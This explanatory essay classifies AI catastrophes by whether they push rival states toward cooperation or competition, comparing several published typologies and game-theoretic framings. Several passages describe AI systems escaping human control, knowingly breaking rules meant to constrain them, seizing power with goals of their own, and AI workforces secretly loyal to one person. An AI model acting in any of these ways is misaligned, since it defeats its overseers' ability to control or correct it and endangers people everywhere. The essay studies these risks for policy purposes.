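# Kinds of AI catastrophe and their effect on cooperation between states

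## What counts as an AI catastrophe and how it can change what states want

An AI catastrophe is an event or process, driven by artificial intelligence, that causes mass death or comparable harm. Writers on international security discuss two kinds of catastrophe that could arise from the rivalry between the United States and China. In the first, a company or government builds an AI system far more capable than any human being, and both countries lose because the system escapes all human control. In the second, the system obeys its builders and gives their government a large enough lead to disarm or subdue its rival, so one country wins and the other loses.

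Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat one state's decisive lead in AI and the escape of an AI system from human control as ways in which the present order of sovereign states could end. No authority stands above states today, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, but either the leading state or the escaped system could come to rule the rest. A government that fears being ruled by another power may find the two outcomes equally bad, but they give it different reasons to deal with its rival. Nobody gains from an escaped system, so each side has a reason to help the other avoid one. A decisive lead benefits the state that holds it, so a government's surest protection may be to take the lead itself. Whether governments respond to the two dangers this differently is an open question, and the answer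 affects which dangers a treaty could realistically cover.

### The main kinds of catastrophe

A catastrophe is existential if humanity could never recover from it. Extinction is the obvious case, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a permanent dystopia. A pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential. Many arguments about the gravest catastrophes concern superintelligence (ASI), a still theoretical form of AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly every domain.

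*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers and of governments, and people cannot stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts only cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a loss would require systems with the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, deployed somewhere that gave them the opportunity. Other definitions are wider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control without any system trying to take it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) searched for a consensus definition, found none, and offers a graded scale that begins with "deviation", harm that people can contain fairly easily.

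Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of these capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. In October, Rendall and colleagues pointed to AI systems that knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. Their evidence includes the investigations that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August 2026 into a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is better evidence about whether AI systems tend to break rules than about whether they could hold out against people determined to stop them.

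*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause harm. The system does what its user wants. The standard example is a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with an AI assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers modified a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. An attacker would still have to make and spread such an agent after designing it.

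*Power concentration* means that AI gives a small group lasting control over a state or the world. Dictators have needed many willing officials, and their regimes have often been vulnerable when they died. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could remove both weaknesses by taking over surveillance and by giving a regime continuity that no human leader can provide.

*Decisive advantage* is a lead in AI large enough to let one state dominate all others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly" that leaves rivals entirely subject to its will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the more extreme outcome would require a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual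 improvement. The leap would also have to break nuclear deterrence, since a rival that could still destroy the leading state's cities would not be entirely subject to its will.

Both requirements are in dispute. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any state could build a large enough lead over its competitors. If they are right, the most one-sided AI catastrophe may never happen. But even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

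### Shared and one-sided harm

*Shared harm* falls on every state, including the one that caused it. *One-sided harm* falls on one state or bloc while a rival is spared or gains. This distinction combines arguments from several parts of the literature and is not an established classification.

A superintelligence that nobody can stop is an almost purely shared harm, while a decisive advantage is almost purely one-sided. Misuse can be either. A contagious pathogen crosses borders, and its makers cannot easily protect their own country, whereas an AI-driven attack on one country's electricity grid may leave its neighbours untouched. Power concentration is harder to classify because the distinction is about harm to states, and a state could win the race while its own citizens lose their freedom. Katzke and Futerman observe that the few officials or executives in charge of a superintelligence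 would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, which would make a coup far easier.

The central hypothesis is that shared harm favours agreement between rival states, while one-sided harm favours rivalry. Both ideas already appear in public debate. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate over a danger to everyone. He is answering President Trump, who described AI as a contest when he told reporters in July that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

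The same project could lead to either outcome. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap in capability that would give a state a decisive advantage is also the situation in which developers are most likely to lose control of the system. Control methods that worked on a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one, and there would be little time to find new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from the problem of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further and argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a plan to use them to dominate the world may be mistaken from the start. Leaders who accepted this would see nothing to gain from winning the race.

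Governments might not accept that the danger is shared, or might accept it and race anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". Officials who think defeat is no better than extinction will compare how likely each is. If they expect a rival to build superintelligence whatever they do, building it themselves and gambling that they can control it can seem less risky. Governments can therefore all understand that they share a danger and still not reach an agreement. This is the most serious difficulty for the hypothesis, and it doesn't depend on governments being ignorant or irrational.

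### The security dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*, the measures that one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978) is the classic treatment of the idea. With AI, the United States may fund a superintelligence project purely to avoid falling behind, and China may see the project as preparation to subjugate it. American advocates of such a project have made that interpretation more plausible. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

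Two simple games describe what can happen next. In both, two states each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. The games differ in how each state ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Race while the rival holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back |
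| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | Hold back while the rival races | Hold back while the rival races |

Only the top two places in the ranking differ, but the consequences are large. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing brings victory if the rival holds back and prevents defeat if the rival races. Both states therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Promising to hold back changes nothing, because each state has a reason to break its promise. To avoid this, the states need a penalty or reward that changes how they rank the outcomes.

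In the *trust dilemma*, a state wants to hold back as long as it believes its rival is doing the same. Mutual restraint and a race can each be stable once both sides expect it. A state that races does so out of suspicion, not greed, so the remedy is reassurance. *Verification*, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is therefore especially valuable, because neither side has a reason to start racing if each can see that the other is holding back.

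Which game fits AI depends heavily on the *winner's advantage*, which is how much better off the first state to reach a powerful AI is than the second. If the advantage is large and safe, states prefer racing alone to any other outcome. If the winner is likely to lose control of what it has built, or to provoke a war before it finishes, they prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because of these two risks and the danger to the winner's own political system. They address people who already believe that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage, and they assume rational, well-informed states that put survival first. A government confident that it could control the system and deter an attack would not share their ranking. An undemocratic government would not be persuaded by their argument about the danger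 to democracy at home.

Jervis's analysis helps explain why the central hypothesis is plausible. He argued that cooperation is more likely when states gain little by cheating and lose little by being cheated, when both gain much from mutual restraint and lose much if neither holds back, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Shared harm increases what both sides lose by racing, while one-sided harm increases what a state gains by cheating and what its rival loses. But a government cannot infer from either kind of harm whether its rival will cooperate, so two pairs of states could face the same danger and behave differently.

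### The prospect of a catastrophe and its occurrence

The claim that catastrophe brings states together mixes two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the prospect of a catastrophe leads governments to agree beforehand, and the second is whether surviving one leads them to agree afterwards.

Before a catastrophe, governments have to act on a danger that nobody has seen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that policy circles often treat loss of control as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it in the same way. This disbelief weakens the case for a treaty, but Rendall and colleagues note that it also makes a government unlikely to go to war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Even officials who take the danger seriously face what the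 *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, they may choose ineffective or harmful policies, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave their societies exposed.

A decisive advantage that would benefit one state and ruin another is a risk to both beforehand, because nobody knows which of them will gain it. Two evenly matched rivals might each prefer that neither gains it, but a state that feels sure of its lead has less reason to agree to that.

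An AI catastrophe can change policy afterwards only if it leaves governments able to act, which extinction would not. This is why the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" in the definition of loss of control is more than a matter of degree. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for responding to such incidents on this difference. A *warning shot* is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could change what governments do. There is much less room for one when a state gains a decisive advantage, because once it has subdued its rivals, it can dictate the terms of any agreement. Bargaining among equals therefore has to happen before the lead becomes decisive.

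It is also far from certain that survivors would decide to cooperate. They would first need to establish who or what caused the incident (*attribution*). Hendrycks and colleagues warn that stealthy AI-driven cyberattacks could lead a victim to retaliate against the wrong country. Two states hurt by an accident might also retaliate against each other if each suspects the other of arranging it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly, in which case governments may never face a single shock that forces them to decide.

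### What different kinds of evidence can show

No state has experienced an AI catastrophe of this size, so all the evidence on how states would respond is indirect. Game-theoretic models show what follows if governments rank the outcomes in a certain way, but not whether real governments rank them that way. Much of the disagreement, including the dispute over the winner's advantage, is about how governments rank them. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one feature of a danger, such as who suffers from it, and see how cooperation changes, but the participants play for small sums and don't have to answer to an army or electorate.

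Crisis games come closer to the decisions officials would face. Katzke and Futerman cite one that simulated an AI race, in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Such games can reveal moves a theorist would miss, but the players know that no one will die, and the designers decide what the technology can do.

In the early 1960s, as *Superintelligence Strategy* notes, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it held back. The two facts are equally useful evidence of how governments act when the stakes are real. Such cases are few, however, and none involved a technology that might itself escape control. Several things also usually changed at once, so it is hard to say how much the type of danger affected what governments did.

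Current diplomacy is the most direct evidence on AI, and it shows which dangers governments are willing to name to each other, but their motives are harder to read. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that American actors have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from a technology industry with an interest in competitive policies. A government that speaks of a race may believe in it, or may want the subsidies and loose regulation that a race would justify.

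## How existing typologies sort AI catastrophes

Most authors who classify AI catastrophes want to help prevent them. They sort the dangers by cause, by speed, or by the problem they would pose for a government. A class that is useful for prevention can still contain dangers that give rival states opposite reasons to act. For instance, poor security at an AI company could let a rival state steal a system, which would benefit that state, or let the system escape, which would threaten everyone.

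### By cause

The simplest division is between misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added *structural* risk, which can arise even if nobody behaves badly and nothing malfunctions, because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

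Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed interpretation, this helped cause and widen the war. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state would fear losing its ability to retaliate and might escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system directly.

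A risk is structural if the danger would remain much the same had one person behaved differently. Some apparent accidents are partly structural. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

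Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that structural risks are also collective risks, so leaders who recognise them can gain by working together even if they otherwise see each other as competitors. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. But the same category includes pressures that drive states apart. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought that the United States would let weapons act autonomously only if its adversaries did so and gained an operational advantage. A Chinese official could hold the same view just as sincerely, and each country would then watch the other for the first sign that it was letting weapons act autonomously. Knowing that a risk is structural is therefore not enough to predict whether states will cooperate on it.

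Hendrycks and colleagues use four categories, each with its own kind of cause:

- *Malicious use* has an intentional cause.
- An *AI race* has a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
- *Organisational risks* are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organisations that build them.
- *Rogue AIs* have an internal cause, such as a flawed objective or a tendency to seek power.

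These categories do not separate shared harm from one-sided harm. Malicious use includes a terrorist's pathogen, which could kill people everywhere, but also a government's use of surveillance to entrench its own rule, which harms its own citizens first. The proposed remedies are also a poor guide to where states could cooperate. The paper's summary lists international coordination as a remedy for the AI race and technical research as the remedy for rogue AIs, even though a rogue superintelligence is the clearest case of shared harm and so should give rivals the most to discuss. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their categories to show where people could intervene, and a race between states is one thing that could produce a rogue AI.

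### By course

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts existential catastrophes by how they would unfold. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, they result from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. "Decisive" here means sudden and final, and does not refer to one state's advantage over another.

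The smaller disruptions could include AI-generated disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses from automation. At first, each might be serious only in one place. But once institutions, markets and public trust had become fragile enough, a modest shock could cause failures to spread from one system to the next.

The speed of a catastrophe does not by itself determine which rival states it would harm. An escaped superintelligence would be a sudden catastrophe for everybody, but a government could use a superintelligence to seize control of the world just as suddenly. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is not about rivalry between states, but it implies that harm may begin as one-sided and end up shared. If AI-generated disinformation weakened one country's elections, a rival might welcome the damage or add to it. The two would have an obvious reason to cooperate only when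 failures began to cross borders, and by then both might have lost much of their ability to respond.

### By several dimensions at once

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category:

- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- *Competency*: whether the harm comes from what an AI system can do or from its failure.
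- *Entity*: whether humans, AI systems or both bring it about.
- *Polarity*: whether a single agent causes it or several agents cause it by interacting.
- *Linearity*: whether events follow a direct chain or involve feedback and cascading failures.
- *Reach*: whether the harm stays mainly with those involved in the activity (internalised) or spills over onto others (externalised).
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

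Chin applies these dimensions to six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. Reach does not separate shared from one-sided harm, although it appears to be the dimension that should. Chin classifies sudden loss of control as internalised even though the example ends in human extinction. Only environmental damage and geopolitical conflict count as externalised. The classification makes some sense if the victims of an attack are "involved" in it, but then reach depends on people's place in a chain of events, not on national borders.

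The two externalised risks, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, have very different politics. Chin compares environmental damage to the thinning of the ozone layer, which governments successfully addressed with the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Chin compares geopolitical conflict to the Cold War, in which the superpowers were hostile for decades and intensified proxy wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan. States may therefore either cooperate or remain hostile when harm spills over onto third parties.

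The order dimension is more informative about rivalry. Geopolitical conflict is the only one of the six that Chin classifies as second-order, because the harm comes from tension over who leads in AI and not from anything an AI system does. Given that tension, almost any incident could start a war, and the remedies are mainly ways to manage relations between governments. Chin acknowledges that he chose the dimensions subjectively and that others could be useful. The scheme has no dimension for how the harm would be divided among rival states.

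### By security problem

National security analysts start from the problems a government would have to deal with. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists such problems. Jim Mitre, who directs research on emerging risks at RAND, an American research organisation, based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

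The five problems are "wonder weapons" that give their owner a sudden military advantage, broader shifts in national power, non-experts who become able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that act on their own, and instability between states. Most of them fit the distinction between shared and one-sided harm fairly well. Wonder weapons and shifts in power favour one state over another, while amateur weapon-makers and uncontrolled artificial agents threaten every government. Instability is different because it is more a condition that makes governments likelier to fight than a separate catastrophe.

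Progress on one of the five problems could unintentionally make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the research company NSI of a talk by Mitre. For example, a government that rushed to build a wonder weapon before its rival would worsen the problem of instability. Rivals might therefore agree on what the five problems are and still disagree about which to tackle first.

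Researchers also disagree about which problems are real. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. He sees a greater danger in the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups, and in campaigns of mass subversion. If he is right, the dangers that deserve most attention are ones that rival governments share. Even so, Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders may act on a mistaken belief in a wonder weapon.

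Rendall and colleagues list three possible consequences of one policy, racing to superintelligence: a state could be overtaken by its rival, the race could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. War would usually hurt both sides, but a state might still prefer it to being overtaken. Because the same race creates all three dangers, they conclude that the United States and China both have a "vital interest" in averting the race. That conclusion depends on how a government weighs the dangers, since officials who fear defeat most may still choose to race.

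*Against racing to AGI* identifies five risks of catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or comparable harm. AI systems with the wrong goals could take power. People could misuse systems that work as intended. One state could start a war to stop another from building AGI. Many smaller disruptions could accumulate until society collapses, as in Kasirzadeh's account. Finally, people could hand over control gradually and voluntarily, because each company or government gains by relying on AI a little more.

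The paper argues that these risks rest on largely separate assumptions. Solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as their users or designers intend, would remove only the risk of a takeover by systems with the wrong goals. The paper adds that evidence against such a takeover might even make catastrophic misuse more likely. Successful alignment research could also weaken governments' incentive to reach an agreement, because it would reduce a danger they share and give them more reliable tools to use against each other.

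A longer list of dangers doesn't necessarily change what a state should do. *Against racing to AGI* adds the extra risks to a simple payoff table, which makes a race worse for both states but still leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid that result, the paper must also claim that a state can use deterrence or cooperation to influence whether its rival races.

### By incentive

No published typology appears to sort AI catastrophes expressly by whether they lead rival states to cooperate or compete. The closest is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of dangerous technologies in general, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation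 that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world also has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially those that involve vital security interests. People and governments have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade.

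He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, each with an imagined example.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate |
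| 2b | Many actors each gain from a slightly damaging activity, and the combined damage is devastating | "Worse global warming": the climate is far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that people discover only by using it | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment produces exotic matter that destroys the planet |

Bostrom argues that withstanding such technologies in general would require much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. Full protection against type 1 would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, perhaps before anyone invented the weapon. Narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make DNA to order, could give partial protection against engineered diseases. For technologies that reward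 whoever attacks first, he recommends using times of relative peace to build stronger mechanisms for resolving international disputes. Type 2b would require an authority that can hold every country to limits on a profitable but damaging activity. For type 0, governments would have to hold back a technology before anyone had seen it do harm.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He does not think the hypothesis settles whether more surveillance or a world government would be desirable. One of the serious objections is that a system that could watch everyone would give whoever ran it much of what they would need for a permanent dictatorship.

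This typology is more useful than the others for predicting cooperation because it describes who would cause the damage and why. It also shows that states may fail to agree even when a catastrophe would harm them all. Extreme global warming would hurt every country, but each would keep the full benefit of its own emissions and bear only part of the damage, so it would prefer others to make the cuts. Every government would want to stop terrorists from building easy nuclear bombs, but few would welcome a rival's inspectors. A hidden danger cannot motivate anyone until somebody suspects it exists. Type 2a is different because the danger comes from what one state could gain, or fears its rival could gain, by attacking.

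Bostrom's typology covers technology in general, but AI could create dangers of every type. A system that helped amateurs make pathogens would create a type-1 vulnerability, and the prospect of a decisive advantage would create a type-2a one. The gradual, voluntary transfer of control to AI resembles type 2b. A superintelligence that escaped without warning would be a type-0 catastrophe. After years of public warnings, however, a government could hardly call that danger hidden. If it built the system anyway to stay ahead of a rival, its behaviour would look more like type 2a.

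### An AI-assisted pandemic in three typologies

Hendrycks and colleagues would classify a pandemic as malicious use if a small group with little training used an AI system to design a contagious virus and then released it. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and access to technology needed to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly. They also note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. They recommend better biosecurity, tighter access to dangerous models and legal liability for AI developers. A government could adopt all of these at home, so classifying the pandemic as malicious use makes it look largely like a matter for domestic law.

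In Chin's scheme, the same pandemic is an intentional, first-order harm with internalised reach. It differs from a cyberattack in only one of the seven dimensions, because a cyberattack need not involve humans. Yet Chin's example of a cyberattack is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at a nuclear plant in Iran, and a virus that spread between people could not be aimed so precisely. The historical example for biological weapons is the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so "internalised" fits that attack much better than it fits a pandemic. The classification does not capture a pandemic's ability to spread across borders, which is why other governments are concerned about it.

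The pandemic is a type-1 catastrophe in Bostrom's typology. Each country's safety depends on how well every other country polices its own laboratories and citizens. Rival governments face a common threat, but they can protect themselves fully only if they accept intrusive monitoring.

Suppose instead that a government makes the virus and secretly vaccinates its own population first. Hendrycks and colleagues would still call the attack malicious use, and Chin would classify it the same way as before. But in Bostrom's typology it would move from type 1 to type 2a, because a powerful actor now expects to gain from the attack. Other states would have reason to develop their own weapons and vaccines, and they could see a proposal for shared laboratory inspections as an attempt to spy. In the first weeks of an outbreak, governments might not know which of the two attacks had happened.

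## What makes a catastrophe draw states together or set them against each other

The same virus could unite rival governments if terrorists released it and divide them if one of the governments did. Whether rivals cooperate therefore depends on more than how the harm is distributed. At least six other factors matter: whether anyone gains from the catastrophe, who causes it, whether the victims can work out who caused it, whether a state can protect itself alone, how visible the danger is beforehand, and whether defending against it also makes a state stronger in war. Researchers have discussed all of these factors, but the combined list is not an established test.

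### Seven criteria

Rivals have the clearest reason to cooperate when a catastrophe would harm both. An escaped superintelligence, for example, would threaten both, so each benefits if the other's laboratories are careful. The harm doesn't have to be equal, but each must expect to lose enough to make prevention worthwhile. A country with plenty of hospitals and vaccine factories may worry less about an engineered pandemic than a country without them.

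A state can gain from actions that risk a catastrophe for every state. If armed forces let AI systems choose targets, the risk of an unintended war may rise for everyone, but the first state to do so may get faster and more effective forces. Each government compares the gain it expects, rightly or wrongly, with its own share of the risk, and may decide to go ahead.

What a government needs from its rival depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger comes from its own laboratories, the government can restrain them without anyone's permission, though it may fall behind. If the danger comes from the rival, the government needs a promise it can trust or a threat the rival believes. Two rivals can both oppose a terrorist group without either giving up a weapon it wants. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that biological and chemical weapons worry him slightly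 less in the hands of states, because states have to fear retaliation and keep their own populations from falling ill. He argues that if AI gave all eight billion people the ability to release a deadly pathogen, more than one would try. No one in particular causes a gradual, voluntary transfer of control to AI, so governments have nobody to threaten or bargain with.

Governments also need to know who caused an incident before they can punish the right party or believe a rival's denial. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says that a large missile strike on a data centre would be obvious, but sabotage, a cyberattack or an assassination might stay secret, so the threat of retaliation deters them less well. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite research which found that AI-generated video could fake a provocation, hide who was responsible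 for it and leave leaders less time to decide. Clear attribution improves relations most after an accident or a terrorist attack, when it can show that the rival was not to blame. It may not improve them if the evidence points to the rival's government.

A state that can protect itself alone has less need for an agreement. For example, it can repair the software that runs its power stations whatever its rival does. But it can do little about a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory abroad, because everybody's safety then depends on the least careful developer. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *Against racing to AGI* argues that adequate remedies for most catastrophic risks from AI would need several or all of the relevant actors to adopt them. Cooperation is more valuable in such cases, but a careless state also has more leverage, because it can demand concessions in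 return for taking care.

Visibility includes both whether leaders can see the danger and whether each government can see what its rival has built. Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about the second. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk lies in a long period before AGI in which governments have to guess at each other's capabilities. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. His position is stronger if racing also makes developers secretive, as *Against racing to AGI* predicts, because a fast race would then not be transparent.

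Some defences, unlike a telephone line between two leaders, also make a state more dangerous to its rival. A technique for keeping a swarm of drones under control also makes the swarm a better weapon. Software that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in other countries' networks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors who checked one would therefore learn military and economic secrets about the other, so a government may refuse inspections even if it wants the agreement they would protect.

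### Seven catastrophes compared

The table below applies the criteria to seven catastrophes. It is a synthesis that no author cited here has proposed. The entries describe typical cases, and specialists would dispute several of them.

| Catastrophe | Who suffers | Who gains | Who causes it | Attribution | Can a state protect itself alone? | Visible beforehand? | Does defence add military strength? | Likely effect on rivals |
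|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Everyone | Nobody | A laboratory in any country | Uncertain | No | Disputed | Often | Draws them together, if both believe in it |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Possibly everyone | The group, but no state | Terrorists or criminals | Uncertain at first | Only partly | Fairly visible | Sometimes | Draws them together |
| Accidental military escalation | Both sides | Neither side | Both sides' forces | Disputed | No | Familiar from the Cold War | Sometimes | Draws them together on narrow measures |
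| Deliberate attack by a state | Mainly the target | The attacker, if it succeeds | A rival government | Clear for missiles, uncertain for sabotage | Partly | Familiar | Yes | Sets them against each other |
| Decisive advantage | Every state but the winner | The winner | The leading state | Clear once the winner uses it | Only by keeping up or by sabotage | Disputed | Yes | Sets them against each other |
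| Seizure of power inside a state | Its own citizens first | A small group | Insiders | Uncertain if they hide it | Mostly | Hard to see | Rarely | Little direct effect |
| Gradual human disempowerment | Everyone, eventually | Early adopters, for a time | Nobody in particular | No single culprit | Only by becoming less competitive | Hard to see | No, restraint costs strength | Common interest but little urgency |

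Loss of control gives rivals the most to gain from cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* explains part of the reason with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the model, an AI developer is safe as long as its systems' capability stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and tests show how close the systems are to it. But a warning from a test is useful only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may not be able to. A race also shortens the time for research, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. An agreement to slow down could therefore give both countries time that neither could safely take alone. The verdict in the table is conditional because many officials doubt the danger.

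Governments find misuse by non-state groups easier to believe in because terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons before. The evidence on how much AI would help them is mixed. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which access to language models made no statistically significant difference to plans for a biological attack. A December 2025 RAND study concluded that newer models could guide users through technical steps in making biological weapons. The two studies used different methods and measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other.

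In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares the position of the United States and China to that of the Cold War superpowers, which came to see that they both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But he adds that biology would be harder to control than nuclear material, because wide access to biological research has enormous benefits and forbidden work is difficult to detect. He is even more pessimistic about cooperation against AI-generated propaganda, because states use propaganda themselves and a rule against it would take away something they want.

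Accidental escalation also threatens both sides. *Against racing to AGI* describes three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence:

- Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing an obvious nuclear threshold, until the victim felt forced to threaten a nuclear response. They might also attack nuclear weapons or command centres very quickly.
- Better tracking of missiles and submarines, which also worries Zwetsloot and Dafoe, could make a rival take ambiguous warnings more seriously.
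- AI systems that advise commanders could recommend escalation, or an enemy could manipulate them. Faster decisions would also leave less time for leaders to call each other.

Mueller, however, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If he is right, a malfunction can cause a crisis, but a leader still has to decide to fight. Measures that give leaders time and information would be especially useful in that case. Governments can adopt some of these without giving up weapons, although each may still want the faster forces that make a crisis dangerous.

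A deliberate attack by a state divides rivals because one of them hopes to gain from it, but they may still reach agreement. Fearon observes that mutual deterrence, arms control and practical difficulties can discourage states from using chemical and biological weapons. Two hostile governments may therefore accept a limit on a weapon that both possess and neither can use safely. Decisive advantage is harder to limit this way because the winner would no longer have to fear retaliation.

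Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a leader or company executive could seize power inside a state by creating an AI workforce that was secretly loyal to one person and might control armies of robots and drones. A rival government might welcome the confusion or fear the new ruler, but it could do little to prevent the coup. No government would let a foreign rival search its ministries and laboratories for hidden loyalties, so the remedies are mainly domestic.

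Gradual disempowerment, the slow and voluntary transfer of control to AI, would involve no attack or accident that forced leaders to respond. According to *Against racing to AGI*, many of the remedies are social rather than technical, such as legislation and changes to institutions, and these are slow. Rival states share an interest in preventing disempowerment, but they have no deadline for acting, and a state that restrains itself first is immediately at a disadvantage.

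### How a danger can change class

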